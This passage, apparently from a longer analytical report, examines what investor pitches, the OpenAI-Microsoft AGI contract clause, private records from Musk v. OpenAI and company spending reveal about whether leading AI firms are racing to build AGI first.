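Outside their prospectuses, the companies have mostly talked to investors about revenue. The clearest exception is a 2023 fundraising pitch in which Anthropic suggested that rivals might never catch whoever built the best models of 2025 and 2026. OpenAI's contract with Microsoft is better evidence than any pitch, because for years both companies stood to gain or lose money depending on when OpenAI reached AGI.

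The law protects investors less in fundraising pitches and earnings calls than in a public share offering. An investor who sues over a misleading statement generally has to prove that the company knew it was false or was reckless about whether it was true. Listed companies are also protected when they make forecasts with suitable warnings. A partner suing over a broken contract doesn't have to prove knowledge or recklessness, so if OpenAI had withheld technology it owed to Microsoft, Microsoft could have sued whatever OpenAI's intentions were.

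### OpenAI's cap on investors' returns

When OpenAI created its for-profit arm in March 2019, it capped the first investors' returns at 100 times what they put in and expected lower caps in later rounds (OpenAI, 2019). Someone who invested $10 million could receive at most $1 billion, and the nonprofit would own everything above that. OpenAI expected that, if it succeeded, this surplus would be orders of magnitude larger than what it would owe to investors and staff.

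OpenAI's paperwork for investors began with large purple boxes stating that the mission came first. Everyone who invested agreed that the company's duty to its Charter outranked their financial stake. Board members who held a stake couldn't vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission. OpenAI also said it was focusing on new technology, "not commercial products", and hoped to work out how to make a return only after it had created safe AGI.

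OpenAI later added a warning on its website that investors could lose all their money and would be wise to view an investment "in the spirit of a donation". Heise's *Investments are donations* pointed out that the stated reason was that nobody could know what role money would play in a world with AGI, rather than the usual one that the business might fail. A lawyer would want any risky start-up to warn about losses, but wouldn't need it to speculate about the future of money, and a company that only wanted customers would probably have left that part out. The speculation is therefore some evidence that OpenAI took AGI seriously, though not that OpenAI needed to be first. Some investors may have read it as a boast.

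The cap was looser than it sounded. In a July 2019 email from court filings reviewed by GeekWire, Microsoft's chief financial officer, Amy Hood, noted that the cap was larger than 90% of public companies. She doubted that it was "terribly constraining nor terribly altruistic", and thought Microsoft would make its real money by selling OpenAI computing power.

Hood's point also limits what the cap can show about motive. The cap would cost investors money only if OpenAI became one of the most valuable companies in the world. Offering it therefore meant giving up a great deal of investors' potential profit if the founders expected to build AGI, but almost nothing if they privately doubted they would.

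According to GeekWire, a January 2023 memo to Microsoft's board projected a return of $92 billion on a total investment of $13 billion in OpenAI, and a footnote showed that figure increasing by 20% a year from 2025. Ten such increases would bring it to about $570 billion. In Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026), Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, defended the investments as having "worked out well because we took the risk".

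OpenAI announced in May 2025 that it would remove the caps, and did so when it restructured that October. The Information reported that the new structure would satisfy a commitment OpenAI had made to investors such as Thrive Capital and SoftBank, and that uncapped returns made a public listing possible again. By October Microsoft's stake was worth about $135 billion, according to OpenAI (2025), well above the $92 billion in the memo. OpenAI thus removed the caps at about the time they would have started to cost investors a lot of money.

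OpenAI put raising money ahead of reserving most of the profits from AGI for the nonprofit. It may have had little choice, since investors could otherwise have refused to pay for more computing power. This greatly affects who would benefit from AGI, but it doesn't show whether OpenAI wanted the money in order to build AGI first.

### The revenue OpenAI promised

OpenAI's early lack of interest in products didn't last. In February 2021, while negotiating another investment, Altman wrote to Microsoft's team that he wanted "to make you all a bunch of money as quickly as we can". In 2022, according to notes by Mira Murati, then one of OpenAI's vice presidents, the goal people mentioned most often inside the company was $100 million in revenue. Altman had told employees that Microsoft's leaders wanted to see that revenue before investing up to $10 billion more. OpenAI hired more salespeople and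 built up its business for corporate customers.

The $100 million revenue target was only 1% of the investment it was supposed to secure. OpenAI could hardly have paid for its research with that amount, so the revenue mattered mainly because it would persuade Microsoft to provide the rest. This supports OpenAI's usual account that customers are a way to fund AGI. But a start-up that only wanted to grow would also try to hit its biggest investor's target, and building a sales force gave OpenAI many employees whose job was to win customers.

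Later forecasts were far larger. In 2025 OpenAI expected to reach $20 billion in annualized revenue by the end of the year, according to The Decoder, and Fortune described forecasts of OpenAI breaking even around 2030. OpenAI was asking investors to accept years of losses, which they might do either because they expected AGI or because they expected ChatGPT to become as profitable as Google Search.

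### What Microsoft would lose if OpenAI built AGI

OpenAI said in July 2019 that building a product to cover its costs "would mean changing our focus". Instead, it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them. Willison (2026) traced the consequences of that wording over the next seven years in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*.

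| Terms | How the companies would establish that OpenAI had AGI | What AGI would cost Microsoft |
|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | OpenAI's nonprofit board would decide | Any right to the AGI itself |
| From 2023, as reported | The system would also have to be able to earn early investors about $100 billion | The same |
| From October 2025 | OpenAI would declare it and an independent panel would verify it | Its share of OpenAI's revenue, some exclusive rights and access to research methods |
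| From April 2026 | AGI no longer affects the payments | No payments, and probably little else |

The 36-page contract from 2019 became public during Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. According to *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed*, the contract defined AGI almost exactly as the Charter does. VentureBeat quoted OpenAI's explanation that AGI would be "excluded from IP licenses and other commercial terms with Microsoft". Microsoft could keep selling the older models but would have no right to AGI.

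The provision gave the six members of OpenAI's board a lot of power over Microsoft, which had invested $13 billion. Microsoft's executives had accepted it in 2019 with few reservations, according to The Information, because people in the industry then regarded AGI as a fantasy.

The profit test gave Microsoft some protection. In December 2024 The Information reported on a 2023 agreement under which OpenAI would count as having AGI only once its systems could generate the maximum profits its earliest investors, including Microsoft, were entitled to, about $100 billion in total. Willison asked whether AGI now simply meant $100 billion in profit. The Decoder described a second requirement, that the system outperform people at most commercially valuable work.

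The profit test is a poor definition of AGI. Alphabet had an operating income of $40.6 billion in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate it would make $100 billion in about seven and a half months, but that wouldn't make Google Search an AGI. An AGI that OpenAI sold cheaply, on the other hand, might fail the test.

The test makes more sense as a payment term. It kept OpenAI from using the clause until Microsoft's full return was within reach. Otherwise, OpenAI's board could have declared AGI early and cut Microsoft off before it had earned its return, or threatened to do so whenever the two companies disagreed. The test is therefore good evidence that Microsoft wanted to protect its return, but poor evidence that OpenAI's researchers thought of AGI in terms of profit. It also left room for dispute, because the reported wording concerned what the systems could earn, not what they had earned.

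In October 2025, Microsoft gave up some of its other rights and gained much better protection against AGI. It could now use OpenAI's models and products until 2032, even after AGI. Piedmont Exedra (2026) reported Nadella's testimony that the early agreements had given Microsoft no interest in OpenAI's technology after AGI, and that the restructuring added it. (One of The Information's sources had said earlier that Microsoft would get everything OpenAI developed by 2030, AGI or not, but Nadella was under oath and knew the contract.)

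Under these terms, Microsoft still stood to lose from AGI. Once the expert panel had verified AGI, OpenAI would stop sharing revenue with Microsoft, and Microsoft would lose its exclusive right to offer OpenAI's models to developers through its cloud service, Azure. Its access to OpenAI's confidential research methods, including models built only for internal use, would end then or in 2030, whichever came first.

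Under the same agreement, Microsoft could "now independently pursue AGI", alone or with other partners, which implies that the earlier terms had restricted it. Before AGI, any model it built for this purpose using OpenAI's technology would have to stay below a limit on computing power, but the limit was far above what the leading models of the time had used. A company that cared above all about being first would be reluctant to free one of the world's richest companies to compete with it. That OpenAI did so is evidence against an overriding wish to be first, but only modest evidence, because OpenAI needed Microsoft's approval to restructure and raise more money. The evidence would be stronger if Microsoft had seemed close to building AGI on its own at the time.

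On February 27, 2026, Microsoft and OpenAI said that the definition of AGI and the process for deciding whether OpenAI had achieved it were unchanged. Two months later they agreed new terms. Microsoft (2026) announced that OpenAI's payments would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a cap that The Information reported was $38 billion. Microsoft's licence still runs until 2032 but is no longer exclusive, and OpenAI can sell all its products through any cloud company. Willison concluded that the AGI clause was dead. For practical purposes he is probably right, but the announcement didn't make clear whether AGI could still end Microsoft's access to OpenAI's research methods.

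### Why a price on AGI is better evidence than a speech

If Altman wrongly says in a speech that AGI is two years away, he may be embarrassed, but a wrong forecast in a contract costs somebody money. Suppose a clause would end Microsoft's rights to AGI, and losing them would cost it $50 billion (an invented figure). If Microsoft thinks there is a 1% chance of AGI during the contract, the clause has an expected cost of $500 million, and Microsoft might accept it without much argument. At 40%, the expected cost is $20 billion, and Microsoft should demand something large in return or insist on removing the clause.

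Microsoft's actions fit this pattern. It accepted the clause in 2019, reportedly got a profit test in 2023 and secured rights to AGI itself in 2025, as the models improved. Its lawyers had no reason to flatter OpenAI, so their growing caution is good evidence that Microsoft had come to think AGI was possible within a few years. They may also have worried that OpenAI would declare AGI without having built it, which the expert panel would also have addressed.

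The April 2026 change reveals more about OpenAI. Under the previous terms, the revenue share lasted until the panel verified AGI. If the panel had done so at the end of 2027, the new terms would leave OpenAI sharing revenue for three more years than it would otherwise have had to. If AGI came after 2030 or the panel never agreed that it had arrived, the new terms would save OpenAI money. (The October agreement also spread the payments over a longer period, so the exact amounts are uncertain.)

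On this point alone, OpenAI made a bad trade if AGI was close and the panel would recognize it quickly. Either OpenAI doubted that a panel would agree with Altman's forecast of AGI before 2027, or it valued the limit on payments and the freedom to sell through other clouds more than what it gave up. The second explanation fits a company competing hard for business customers, but it also fits a company that wanted those customers' money for AGI research.

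Even a contract that attaches financial consequences to AGI can't show why OpenAI wanted the clause. Its leaders may have wanted to prevent a single corporation from controlling AGI, as the nonprofit's purpose would suggest. They may also have wanted to keep their most valuable future product for themselves, or to have something to bargain with later. The clause also never rewarded OpenAI for reaching AGI before Google or Anthropic, since it would have worked the same way if OpenAI had come third.

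### Anthropic's forecast that leaders would become uncatchable

Anthropic made a much more direct claim about the value of being ahead in a fundraising deck that TechCrunch obtained in April 2023. Slashdot's *Inside Google-Backed Anthropic's $5 Billion, 4-Year Plan To Take on OpenAI* summarized the plan as raising up to $5 billion over two years, competing with OpenAI and entering more than a dozen major industries. Anthropic wanted to build a model, provisionally called Claude-Next, ten times as capable as the strongest AI of the day, and expected this to require spending $1 billion over 18 months. AIwire's *AI Startup Anthropic Pursues $5B Investment for OpenAI Showdown* (2023) quoted Anthropic's description of a "next-gen algorithm for AI self-teaching".

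The deck said such models could begin to automate large parts of the economy, and predicted that the companies with the best 2025–26 models would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles".

By late 2026 this hadn't happened among the leaders. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were all still near the front. The success of OpenAI's Astra had helped slow Anthropic's growth, and customers weren't behaving as if any of the three had an uncatchable lead.

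But Anthropic predicted a lasting lead for "companies", in the plural, so several could be too far ahead to catch at the same time. Some readers took "anyone" to mean newcomers, and the forecast has been more accurate on that reading. Meta, with far more money than most newcomers could raise, was still struggling to keep up with the other three in August 2026. The "subsequent cycles" have also barely begun. The stronger version would require one or two companies to get far ahead of the rest quickly, most plausibly through recursive self-improvement.

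A company's leaders would have a strong reason to race if they believed the forecast, whether or not it was right. The forecast comes close to saying that those who get ahead will stay ahead, a statement that does not appear in Anthropic's prospectus. It was also useful for seeking $5 billion, because it implied that investors couldn't wait and back the winner later. Ordinary software start-ups often promise investors a market in which the winner takes nearly everything.

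If half of companies racing to be first would put such a forecast in a pitch, and a quarter of companies racing for customers would, then someone who started at even odds should put the chance that Anthropic was racing to be first at 67%. Both fractions are guesses, but the second shouldn't be tiny. The deck is also more than three years old, and Anthropic had only just begun to sell its models at the time.

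### Why Alphabet and Meta say they spend so much

Alphabet and Meta have to explain their AI spending to shareholders every three months. In July 2024, when Alphabet had little AI revenue to point to, its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told analysts that the risk of investing too little was dramatically greater than the risk of investing too much. He said that if Alphabet overbuilt, the data centres would last for years and the company could use them for something else. This argument doesn't depend on AGI, because any company with a profitable search engine might worry that a rival's chatbot would take its users.

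In 2025 Alphabet's executives increasingly cited cloud customers who wanted more computing power than the company could supply. By October 2026, cloud revenue had risen 103% in a year to $30.7 billion, largely because businesses wanted AI, and the cloud unit's operating income had roughly tripled to $11.1 billion, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). Pichai credited AI with the fastest growth in search queries in five years and said that the Gemini app had reached a billion users.

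Alphabet used to justify its spending by pointing to a risk it couldn't ignore, and now it points to sales it has already made. The newer explanation is a more convincing business case, but it makes the spending weaker evidence of a race to AGI, because good sales would justify much of it without one. Alphabet is also still spending ahead of its income. *Alphabet's Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion* (Gerut, 2026) reports record capital spending for the quarter and free cash flow of minus $9.1 billion. Alphabet's leaders must expect demand to keep growing, or have reasons for building that they don't emphasize to analysts.

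Meta has no comparable cloud business, so Zuckerberg has had to point more to advertising and to what AI might earn later. In April 2024 he told investors that new AI products would take years to make much money, and suggested that Meta might eventually charge businesses for messaging, put ads in AI conversations or sell access to larger models. That July he said he would rather build capacity before Meta needed it than build it too late. A year later, on the day of his letter about personal superintelligence, Meta told analysts that a new AI model had raised the rate at which people acted on its ads by about 5% on Instagram and 3% on Facebook.

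Zuckerberg gave his fullest explanation on the October 2025 call. He said Meta was building early to be ready for the most optimistic cases. If superintelligence arrived soon, Meta would be in an ideal position. If it took longer, Meta would use the extra computers to improve its existing business, and at worst it would stop building for a while until it had grown enough to use what it had.

This fallback changes the calculation behind Zuckerberg's remark the month before about misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars. If Meta could recover three quarters of the money through better advertising, it would lose only $50 billion. At a 10% chance of early superintelligence, building fast would then make sense if being late would cost Meta more than $450 billion, compared with $1.8 trillion if it recovered nothing. Someone with quite modest expectations about superintelligence could accept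 that bet. The plan he described to investors is therefore weaker evidence of a race to superintelligence than his podcast remark.

Investors weren't reassured, and Meta's shares fell about 11% the next day, although the company had also reported a tax charge of almost $16 billion. In January 2026 Meta again attributed the planned growth in its capital spending to both its superintelligence lab and its core business.

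### Whether investors hear a different aim

OpenAI has told investors and the public much the same thing at any given time, and both could see it becoming more commercial. In 2019 it published the terms that put the mission ahead of investors' returns. Altman's 2021 email emphasized profit more than OpenAI's public writing did at the time, but by September 2025 he was publicly calling computing power the key to increasing revenue.

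Anthropic's two audiences heard noticeably different things in the spring of 2023. In March it stressed safety research and the danger of speeding up progress in *Core Views on AI Safety*. A month later reporters had the deck in which it was asking for billions of dollars to build something ten times as capable as anything available. The two accounts are compatible, because a careful company would need to be among the leaders before the others became uncatchable. But Anthropic gave the public its reasons for caution and gave investors its reasons for hurrying. (One leaked deck may not be typical of its pitches, since reporters tend to publish the lines that surprise them.)

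Anthropic's later forecasts to investors were more conventional. In 2025 it projected that revenue would rise to $70 billion by 2028, with over 80% coming from businesses and developers who build on its models. By the third quarter of 2026, its revenue was close to that annual rate. Amodei also joked to Fortune that a business should bring in cash and not set it on fire. That standard looks more awkward now that Anthropic itself has committed to spend about $895 billion.

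Alphabet's leaders emphasize different things. Pichai tells shareholders about cloud customers and search, while Hassabis talks publicly about AGI, and Brin told staff in February 2025 that the final race to AGI was under way. Shareholders can read these remarks in the newspapers, so Alphabet isn't hiding AGI from them. Pichai controls the budget more directly than Hassabis, which is a reason to take the commercial explanation seriously. But Brin and Page have the votes to overrule Pichai, and they don't have to explain themselves on earnings calls.

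Zuckerberg tells Meta's investors much the same thing about superintelligence as he tells the public, and adds that if it comes late, the computers will still be useful for advertising. He has little need to hide aims that shareholders dislike, because they can't remove him. The public and investor messages differ more at xAI. Its public mission is to understand the universe, but when SpaceX sold shares, it gave investors an estimate of how much businesses might spend on AI.

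## Private records opened in Musk v. OpenAI

Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI made public private emails, text messages and parts of a co-founder's journal, most of them from 2015 to 2018. In them, OpenAI's founders plan to build AGI before Google does, an aim they left out of their founding announcement. The founders hardly mention customers and discuss money mainly as a way to buy computing power, though at least one of them also wanted to be rich.

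These messages are better evidence of motive than a mission statement because the founders didn't write them for the public. But nearly all of them date from before OpenAI had a product to sell, so they are much better evidence of why the founders started the company than of what it wants now.

### What the court decided

Musk gave OpenAI about $38 million in its early years. He sued in a California state court in February 2024, dropped that case and sued again in federal court in August. Two of his 26 original claims went to trial, according to Tech Brew (2026). In those claims, he alleged that Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had breached a charitable trust by accepting donations for a charity and then turning it into a business, and that they had unjustly enriched themselves by doing so. He also accused Microsoft of helping them. Arab News' *Musk testifies at OpenAI trial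 it's not OK to 'loot a charity'* reported that he wanted $150 billion to go to OpenAI's charitable arm and OpenAI to return to nonprofit status.

Musk dropped his fraud claims two days before the trial, according to AI Law Wiki's *Musk v Altman et al*, so the jury did not decide whether the founders had defrauded him. The trial opened in Oakland on April 27, 2026 and lasted three weeks. On May 18 the nine jurors took less than two hours to decide unanimously that he had sued too late. Their verdict was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers immediately adopted it and dismissed the claims.

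The jurors answered only the timing questions on their verdict form, as The Decoder (2026) pointed out. Neither they nor the judge decided whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission. The verdict implies that Musk knew, or should have known, enough to sue earlier. According to The American Bazaar, OpenAI argued that any harm had happened before 2021. By then it had publicly set up a for-profit arm and taken Microsoft's money.

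Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. Goldman (2026), in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, reported that Gonzalez Rogers expected the appeal to be difficult because the date by which he should have sued is a question of fact, and she thought the evidence supported the jury. On its page about the dispute, OpenAI says "the court has affirmed" the verdict. This probably means that Gonzalez Rogers accepted the verdict, not that Musk has lost an appeal.

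### The plan to beat Google

The private and public accounts differ most about being first and about profit.

| Date | In private | In public | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Build the first general AI, before Google | Advance AI for everyone's benefit | They differ about being first |
| 2016 | Share less research as AGI gets closer | Share research now, perhaps not always | They agree on the policy but not on all the reasons |
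| 2017 | Create a for-profit company | OpenAI is a nonprofit | They differ |
| February 2018 | Musk thinks OpenAI will fail without Tesla | Musk leaves the board to avoid a conflict of interest | The public account leaves out most of the story |
| April 2018 | Altman plans to take investors' money, with a limit on their returns | The Charter says OpenAI will need substantial resources | They agree, but the Charter doesn't mention investors |

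On May 25, 2015, Altman wrote to Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, so he thought "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". He proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI" that would give the technology to the world through a nonprofit. A month later he described the project's mission as "to create the first general AI" and use it to empower individuals, and Musk agreed.

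Few records from the five companies state the aim of arriving first so directly. Altman was trying to win over a rich backer, so he had a reason to sound ambitious. But he also planned to give researchers shares in the start-ups funded by Y Combinator, the investment firm he ran, so that their reward was "uncorrelated to what they build". That plan is harder to explain as salesmanship, because a company that wanted customers would normally tie pay to its own success.

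In his first email, Altman also allowed for losing the race, since "someone other than Google" could be another lab he trusted. OpenAI made a similar allowance three years later in the Charter's stop-and-assist clause.

The public announcement in December 2015 did not mention beating Google. Brockman had told Musk that he wanted OpenAI to enter the field "as a neutral group" and get people talking about humanity winning rather than any one company. Brockman thought this was also the best way to make OpenAI a leading research institution. Musk wrote more bluntly, three days before the announcement, that "the whole point of this release is to attract top talent."

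Musk also advised the others to announce $1 billion in funding, because $100 million would sound hopeless next to what Google and Facebook were spending. He promised to cover whatever other donors didn't. OpenAI announced the $1 billion, though it said it would spend only a tiny fraction of that in the next few years. According to OpenAI figures cited by Fortune (2024), it raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from others as a nonprofit. Musk chose the $1 billion figure at least partly for how it would look, though the founders may have meant to raise the rest if they needed it.

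In January 2016 a correspondent warned Musk that publishing AI research could be dangerous. Ilya Sutskever, who led OpenAI's research, replied that it would make sense to become less open as the company got closer to building AI. In his view, the "Open" in OpenAI meant that everyone should benefit from AI, and "it's totally OK to not share the science". He added that sharing everything was the right strategy for a while, "for recruitment purposes". Musk answered "Yup".

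Ten years later, Musk's lawyer told the jury that OpenAI's mission had been "the safe, open development of artificial intelligence", as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. Musk's "Yup" makes it hard to argue that OpenAI betrayed him by becoming secretive. The founders also didn't entirely hide their view. In a reply he drafted to a *Wired* fact checker in March 2016, Brockman said that giving away research was best for now but might not be for a dangerous technology, though he didn't mention recruitment.

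### The 2017 dispute over control

By mid-2017, the founders thought they would need far more computing power. In an email titled "The business of building AGI", which OpenAI (2024) later published, Sutskever told Musk and Brockman that OpenAI needed the best AI results every year and had to "lock down an overwhelming hardware advantage". He thought AGI might take as little as six to eight years and less than $10 billion of hardware. Despite the title, he didn't mention any product or customer.

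The email fits a race to arrive first much better than a plan to share a market, which wouldn't require an overwhelming advantage. Sutskever was writing to Musk, OpenAI's largest donor, but Musk needed little persuading because he had already asked how to make sure that computing power didn't hold the lab back.

OpenAI has argued since March 2024 that it became commercial because AGI would cost billions of dollars a year, more than donors would give. The emails mostly support this, though the need wasn't immediate. In 2017, Sutskever asked for at most $18 million for hardware and running costs over the next year. That November, Brockman estimated that OpenAI would need no more than $150 million in 2018, and noted that extra money wouldn't yet speed up the team's work. But OpenAI raised only about that much from donors in all its time as a nonprofit, so the founders had good reason to doubt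 that donations would ever reach $10 billion.

Musk and the other founders agreed that summer to create a for-profit company, then disagreed over who would run it. Musk wanted more than half of the shares, initial control and to be chief executive, although he said his control would shrink quickly as the board grew. According to OpenAI, he also said he needed $80 billion for a city on Mars. On September 15 his wealth manager registered a public benefit corporation called Open Artificial Intelligence Technologies, Inc. Musk can't have thought that a for-profit company was wrong in itself, though he could consistently object to how OpenAI later treated the charity.

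Five days later, Brockman and Sutskever told Musk his terms could leave him with "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". They wrote that OpenAI's goal was "to make the future good and to avoid an AGI dictatorship". Musk replied that he would stop funding OpenAI unless they committed to staying. According to Brockman's notes, Musk later said he had been providing 70% of the cash.

Refusing Musk was therefore expensive. The refusal fits people who thought AGI was coming and cared who controlled it, because a team that only wanted to grow would have been more tempted by his money. However, founders of ordinary start-ups also dislike giving one investor complete control. Altman gave the same reason in court nine years later, testifying that "we didn't think AGI could be under the control of any one person", according to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026).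 He had an obvious interest in saying so, but the 2017 email shows that the worry came long before the lawsuit.

In the same email, Brockman and Sutskever admitted that they had let the prospect of a "financial return 2-3 years down the line" drive their decisions, and that they hadn't pushed harder on control because they thought their own shares would be good enough. These admissions are unusually credible because they made the two men look worse to the people they were negotiating with.

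They also asked Altman, "Is AGI truly your primary motivation?", how it connected to his political goals, and why he cared so much about the title of chief executive when his reasons kept changing. His only written answer in the record is that he remained enthusiastic about the nonprofit structure. Two people who worked with Altman every week were unsure what he wanted, so outsiders should be cautious about inferring his motives from blog posts.

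OpenAI still presented itself to the public as a nonprofit working for humanity. None of the founders said publicly that they had spent the summer dividing up shares in a company. This is the widest gap between their private and public statements about profit.

### Brockman's journal

Musk's lawyers obtained Brockman's private journal before the trial. In it, during the 2017 talks, Brockman had wondered whether Musk was the "glorious leader" he would choose, then asked himself, "Financially what will take me to $1B?" Brockman testified that he had been trying to work out whether he would be satisfied with his working life, and that the mission was his first priority. He also revealed that his stake in OpenAI was worth about $30 billion.

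The question shows that Brockman wanted to be very rich, but it's poor evidence of which race he wanted OpenAI to run, because a share of either the first AGI or a popular chatbot could make him a billionaire.

The line is also weaker evidence because of how it reached the public. Suppose, using invented figures, that a founder who cares mainly about the mission mentions getting rich in one journal entry out of 200, and a founder who cares mainly about money does so in one out of 20. A random entry from the second founder's journal would be ten times as likely to mention it as one from the first. But lawyers read the whole journal. If each journal has 500 entries, they have about a 92% chance of finding at least one such entry in the first and are almost certain to find one in the second, so finding one is almost no evidence of which founder wrote it.

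The entries of November 6, 2017 are more informative because OpenAI published longer passages from them. After a breakfast with Sutskever, Brockman wrote that "we truly want the b-corp", meaning a public benefit corporation. He thought they couldn't tell Musk they were committed to the nonprofit, because "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie". He also wrote that it would be wrong and "pretty morally bankrupt" to "steal the non-profit" from Musk by converting it without him.

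Musk's lawyers presented these lines almost as a confession. OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) replies that Brockman was deciding what he must not do, and that he and Sutskever never made the commitment Musk wanted. The context helps OpenAI. On the same day, Sutskever had said that his preferences were not fixed and he could be happy with a nonprofit. Musk's filing also quoted him as wanting an "essentially philanthropic endeavor", but left out that he was discussing how to turn OpenAI into a B-corp or an ordinary corporation.

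But the longer passages raise new problems for OpenAI. "The true answer is that we want him out," Brockman wrote. He also expected Musk to say, correctly, that "we weren't honest with him in the end" about still wanting a for-profit company without him. OpenAI insists that nobody lied to Musk, but Brockman was evidently less comfortable about it at the time.

OpenAI's defenders point out that private thoughts are not company policy, and the founders didn't act on all of these. They kept Musk on the board and tried to raise donations. Lopatto (2026), who covered the trial, reported Brockman's testimony that removing Musk had felt right for the mission but wrong personally. Yet 16 months after the entry, OpenAI created a for-profit arm without Musk. He had already left the board, the nonprofit still controlled the company, and Altman had sent him the announcement in advance. Musk asked only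 that it say he had no financial interest. These facts probably matter to whether OpenAI treated him fairly, but the founders eventually got something close to what they had wanted in 2017.

### Musk's plan for Tesla

After the talks failed, Musk wanted OpenAI to join Tesla. In January 2018 Andrej Karpathy, who had left OpenAI to run Tesla's self-driving programme, sent him the business case. Karpathy wrote that OpenAI was burning cash and couldn't seriously compete with Google, and that building a product of its own would "steal focus from AI research". Tesla could instead be OpenAI's "cash cow", selling self-driving cars and using the revenue to pay for AI. Musk forwarded this to Brockman and Sutskever and said Karpathy was "exactly right".

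In this plan, customers were a means to AGI, and the people who proposed it weren't trying to impress the public. It would also have benefited Tesla by giving it OpenAI's help with self-driving. According to OpenAI, Musk had already used the lab this way in early 2017, when he asked it to send researchers to work on Tesla's self-driving software, and he then hired Karpathy away. Someone who cared only about beating Google to AGI would have been reluctant to move one of the lab's best researchers to a car product.

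Brockman made a similar observation in his journal. Shivon Zilis, Musk's go-between with OpenAI, had told him that Musk wouldn't risk his personal fortune on the lab because he wouldn't give up on Mars. If Musk really thought AGI would come first and change everything, Brockman asked, "then why not?" The question is fair, but Musk may have thought OpenAI would lose even with his money. He seems to have wanted badly to beat Google, but not enough to give up Mars or share control.

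OpenAI announced in February 2018 that Musk was leaving its board to avoid a future conflict with Tesla's AI work. That was true, but it left out his failed bid for control and his private view that OpenAI was "on a path of certain failure relative to Google". The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported from the trial that Musk called a young safety researcher a "jackass" at an all-hands meeting for warning him that a race to AGI could be unsafe. Musk had spent years telling the public that AI was dangerous, and he may have believed it and still thought that losing to Google was worse.

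Brockman answered Musk's prediction of failure on January 31 with a long email that reads like a rough draft of the Charter. He wrote that "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies" and that OpenAI should not be willing to destroy the world in a "down-to-the-wire race". OpenAI published the stop-and-assist clause about ten weeks later, and the email makes it less likely that the company invented the clause purely for publicity. But Brockman also called the moral high ground "our biggest tool", so he saw its public value too.

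OpenAI was less frank about money in the Charter. In late March, Zilis told Musk that Altman was working on a way for four or five large companies to invest, with their returns capped at 50 times what they put in. Musk already knew of this plan when Altman sent him a draft of the Charter on April 2, and he replied that the draft sounded fine. The public learned about the investors a year later.

OpenAI's other main defence is that Musk sued to help xAI. He had a competitor's interest. In 2025 he led a group of for-profit investors that offered about $97 billion for the nonprofit's assets, and he admitted in court that xAI had "partly" used OpenAI's models to train its own. This is a good reason to distrust his account of the lawsuit, but much less reason to distrust the emails, which he and his co-founders wrote years before xAI existed. The emails may also be a guide to xAI, since Musk's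 control of SpaceX gives him roughly the power over an AI lab that Brockman and Sutskever refused him.

### What the exhibits leave out

Lawyers for both sides chose what to show, and OpenAI published its own selection, with some passages blacked out. Most of the emails are by Musk, Altman, Brockman, Sutskever or Zilis, so they are little evidence of what OpenAI's other researchers wanted.

The founders also kept some subjects out of writing. In December 2018, while he was negotiating to move OpenAI's computing to Microsoft, Altman offered to tell Musk about fundraising and hardware but said he "would prefer not to put either of those in email". Money may therefore have mattered more in their conversations than in their messages. The trial testimony, by contrast, is incomplete on AI's dangers, because Gonzalez Rogers would not let the AI researcher Stuart Russell tell jurors that AGI might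 cause human extinction, which she thought would be prejudicial.

No court has made public a comparable set of founders' emails from Anthropic or Meta. OpenAI can look more calculating than those companies simply because its president's journal is public. Anthropic's founders may have had equally awkward discussions about shares and control in 2021. A fair comparison has to rely mostly on the kinds of evidence that exist for all five companies.

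### DeepMind as its rivals saw it

Lopatto and Field (2026) call DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis a "constant figure of fear" for Musk and other OpenAI leaders. In February 2016 Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that its victory would be very bad news because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". He thought DeepMind's chance of success would probably pass 10% within two or three years. Brockman and Sutskever shared his fear that Hassabis could create an AGI dictatorship.

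None of these emails quotes Hassabis as wanting anything of the kind. DeepMind's leaders reportedly asked Google for a separate legal structure because they, too, worried about who would control AGI. If so, both labs were trying to keep AGI out of the wrong hands, though OpenAI's founders did not trust DeepMind with it.

The rivals' reports of what DeepMind did are a little more useful than their guesses about its aims. On the day OpenAI launched, Altman told Musk he had heard that DeepMind would make "massive counteroffers" to everyone who had joined, to try to kill the new lab. OpenAI raised its founding researchers' salaries by $100,000 each. But Altman was repeating a rumour, and a company in either race would try hard to keep good researchers.

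Karpathy estimated that DeepMind had spent about $250 million in 2016, not counting computing power, which was little more than 1% of Alphabet's profit. Alphabet could afford that whether or not DeepMind ever sold anything. Sutskever had heard that DeepMind's researchers lost computing capacity when colleagues at Google Brain ran large experiments. This was gossip about a competitor, but if true, Google wasn't yet giving the lab that OpenAI feared most priority on its computers.

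## What the companies spent, refused and gave up

The emails from Musk's lawsuit are mostly too old to show what the companies want now. Their recent choices are better evidence, especially those that helped a company win one prize but made the other harder to win. SpaceX made the most revealing choice in 2026, when it began renting computers to xAI's rival labs. Anthropic turned away the most business, but some of its sacrifices made both prizes harder to win, and it dropped its strongest promise to pause.

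### Spending against revenue

The table compares what each company spends with what it earns. The rows aren't strictly comparable, because Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX buy data centres that last for years, while OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rent theirs. Alphabet's and SpaceX's figures also include a lot of business outside their AI labs.

| Company | Spending | Revenue | Spending as a share of revenue |
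|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | About $50 billion on computing, planned for 2026 | About $40 billion a year, at the rate of the third quarter of 2026 | 125% |
| SpaceX | $20.7 billion of capital spending in 2025 | $18.7 billion in 2025 | 111% |
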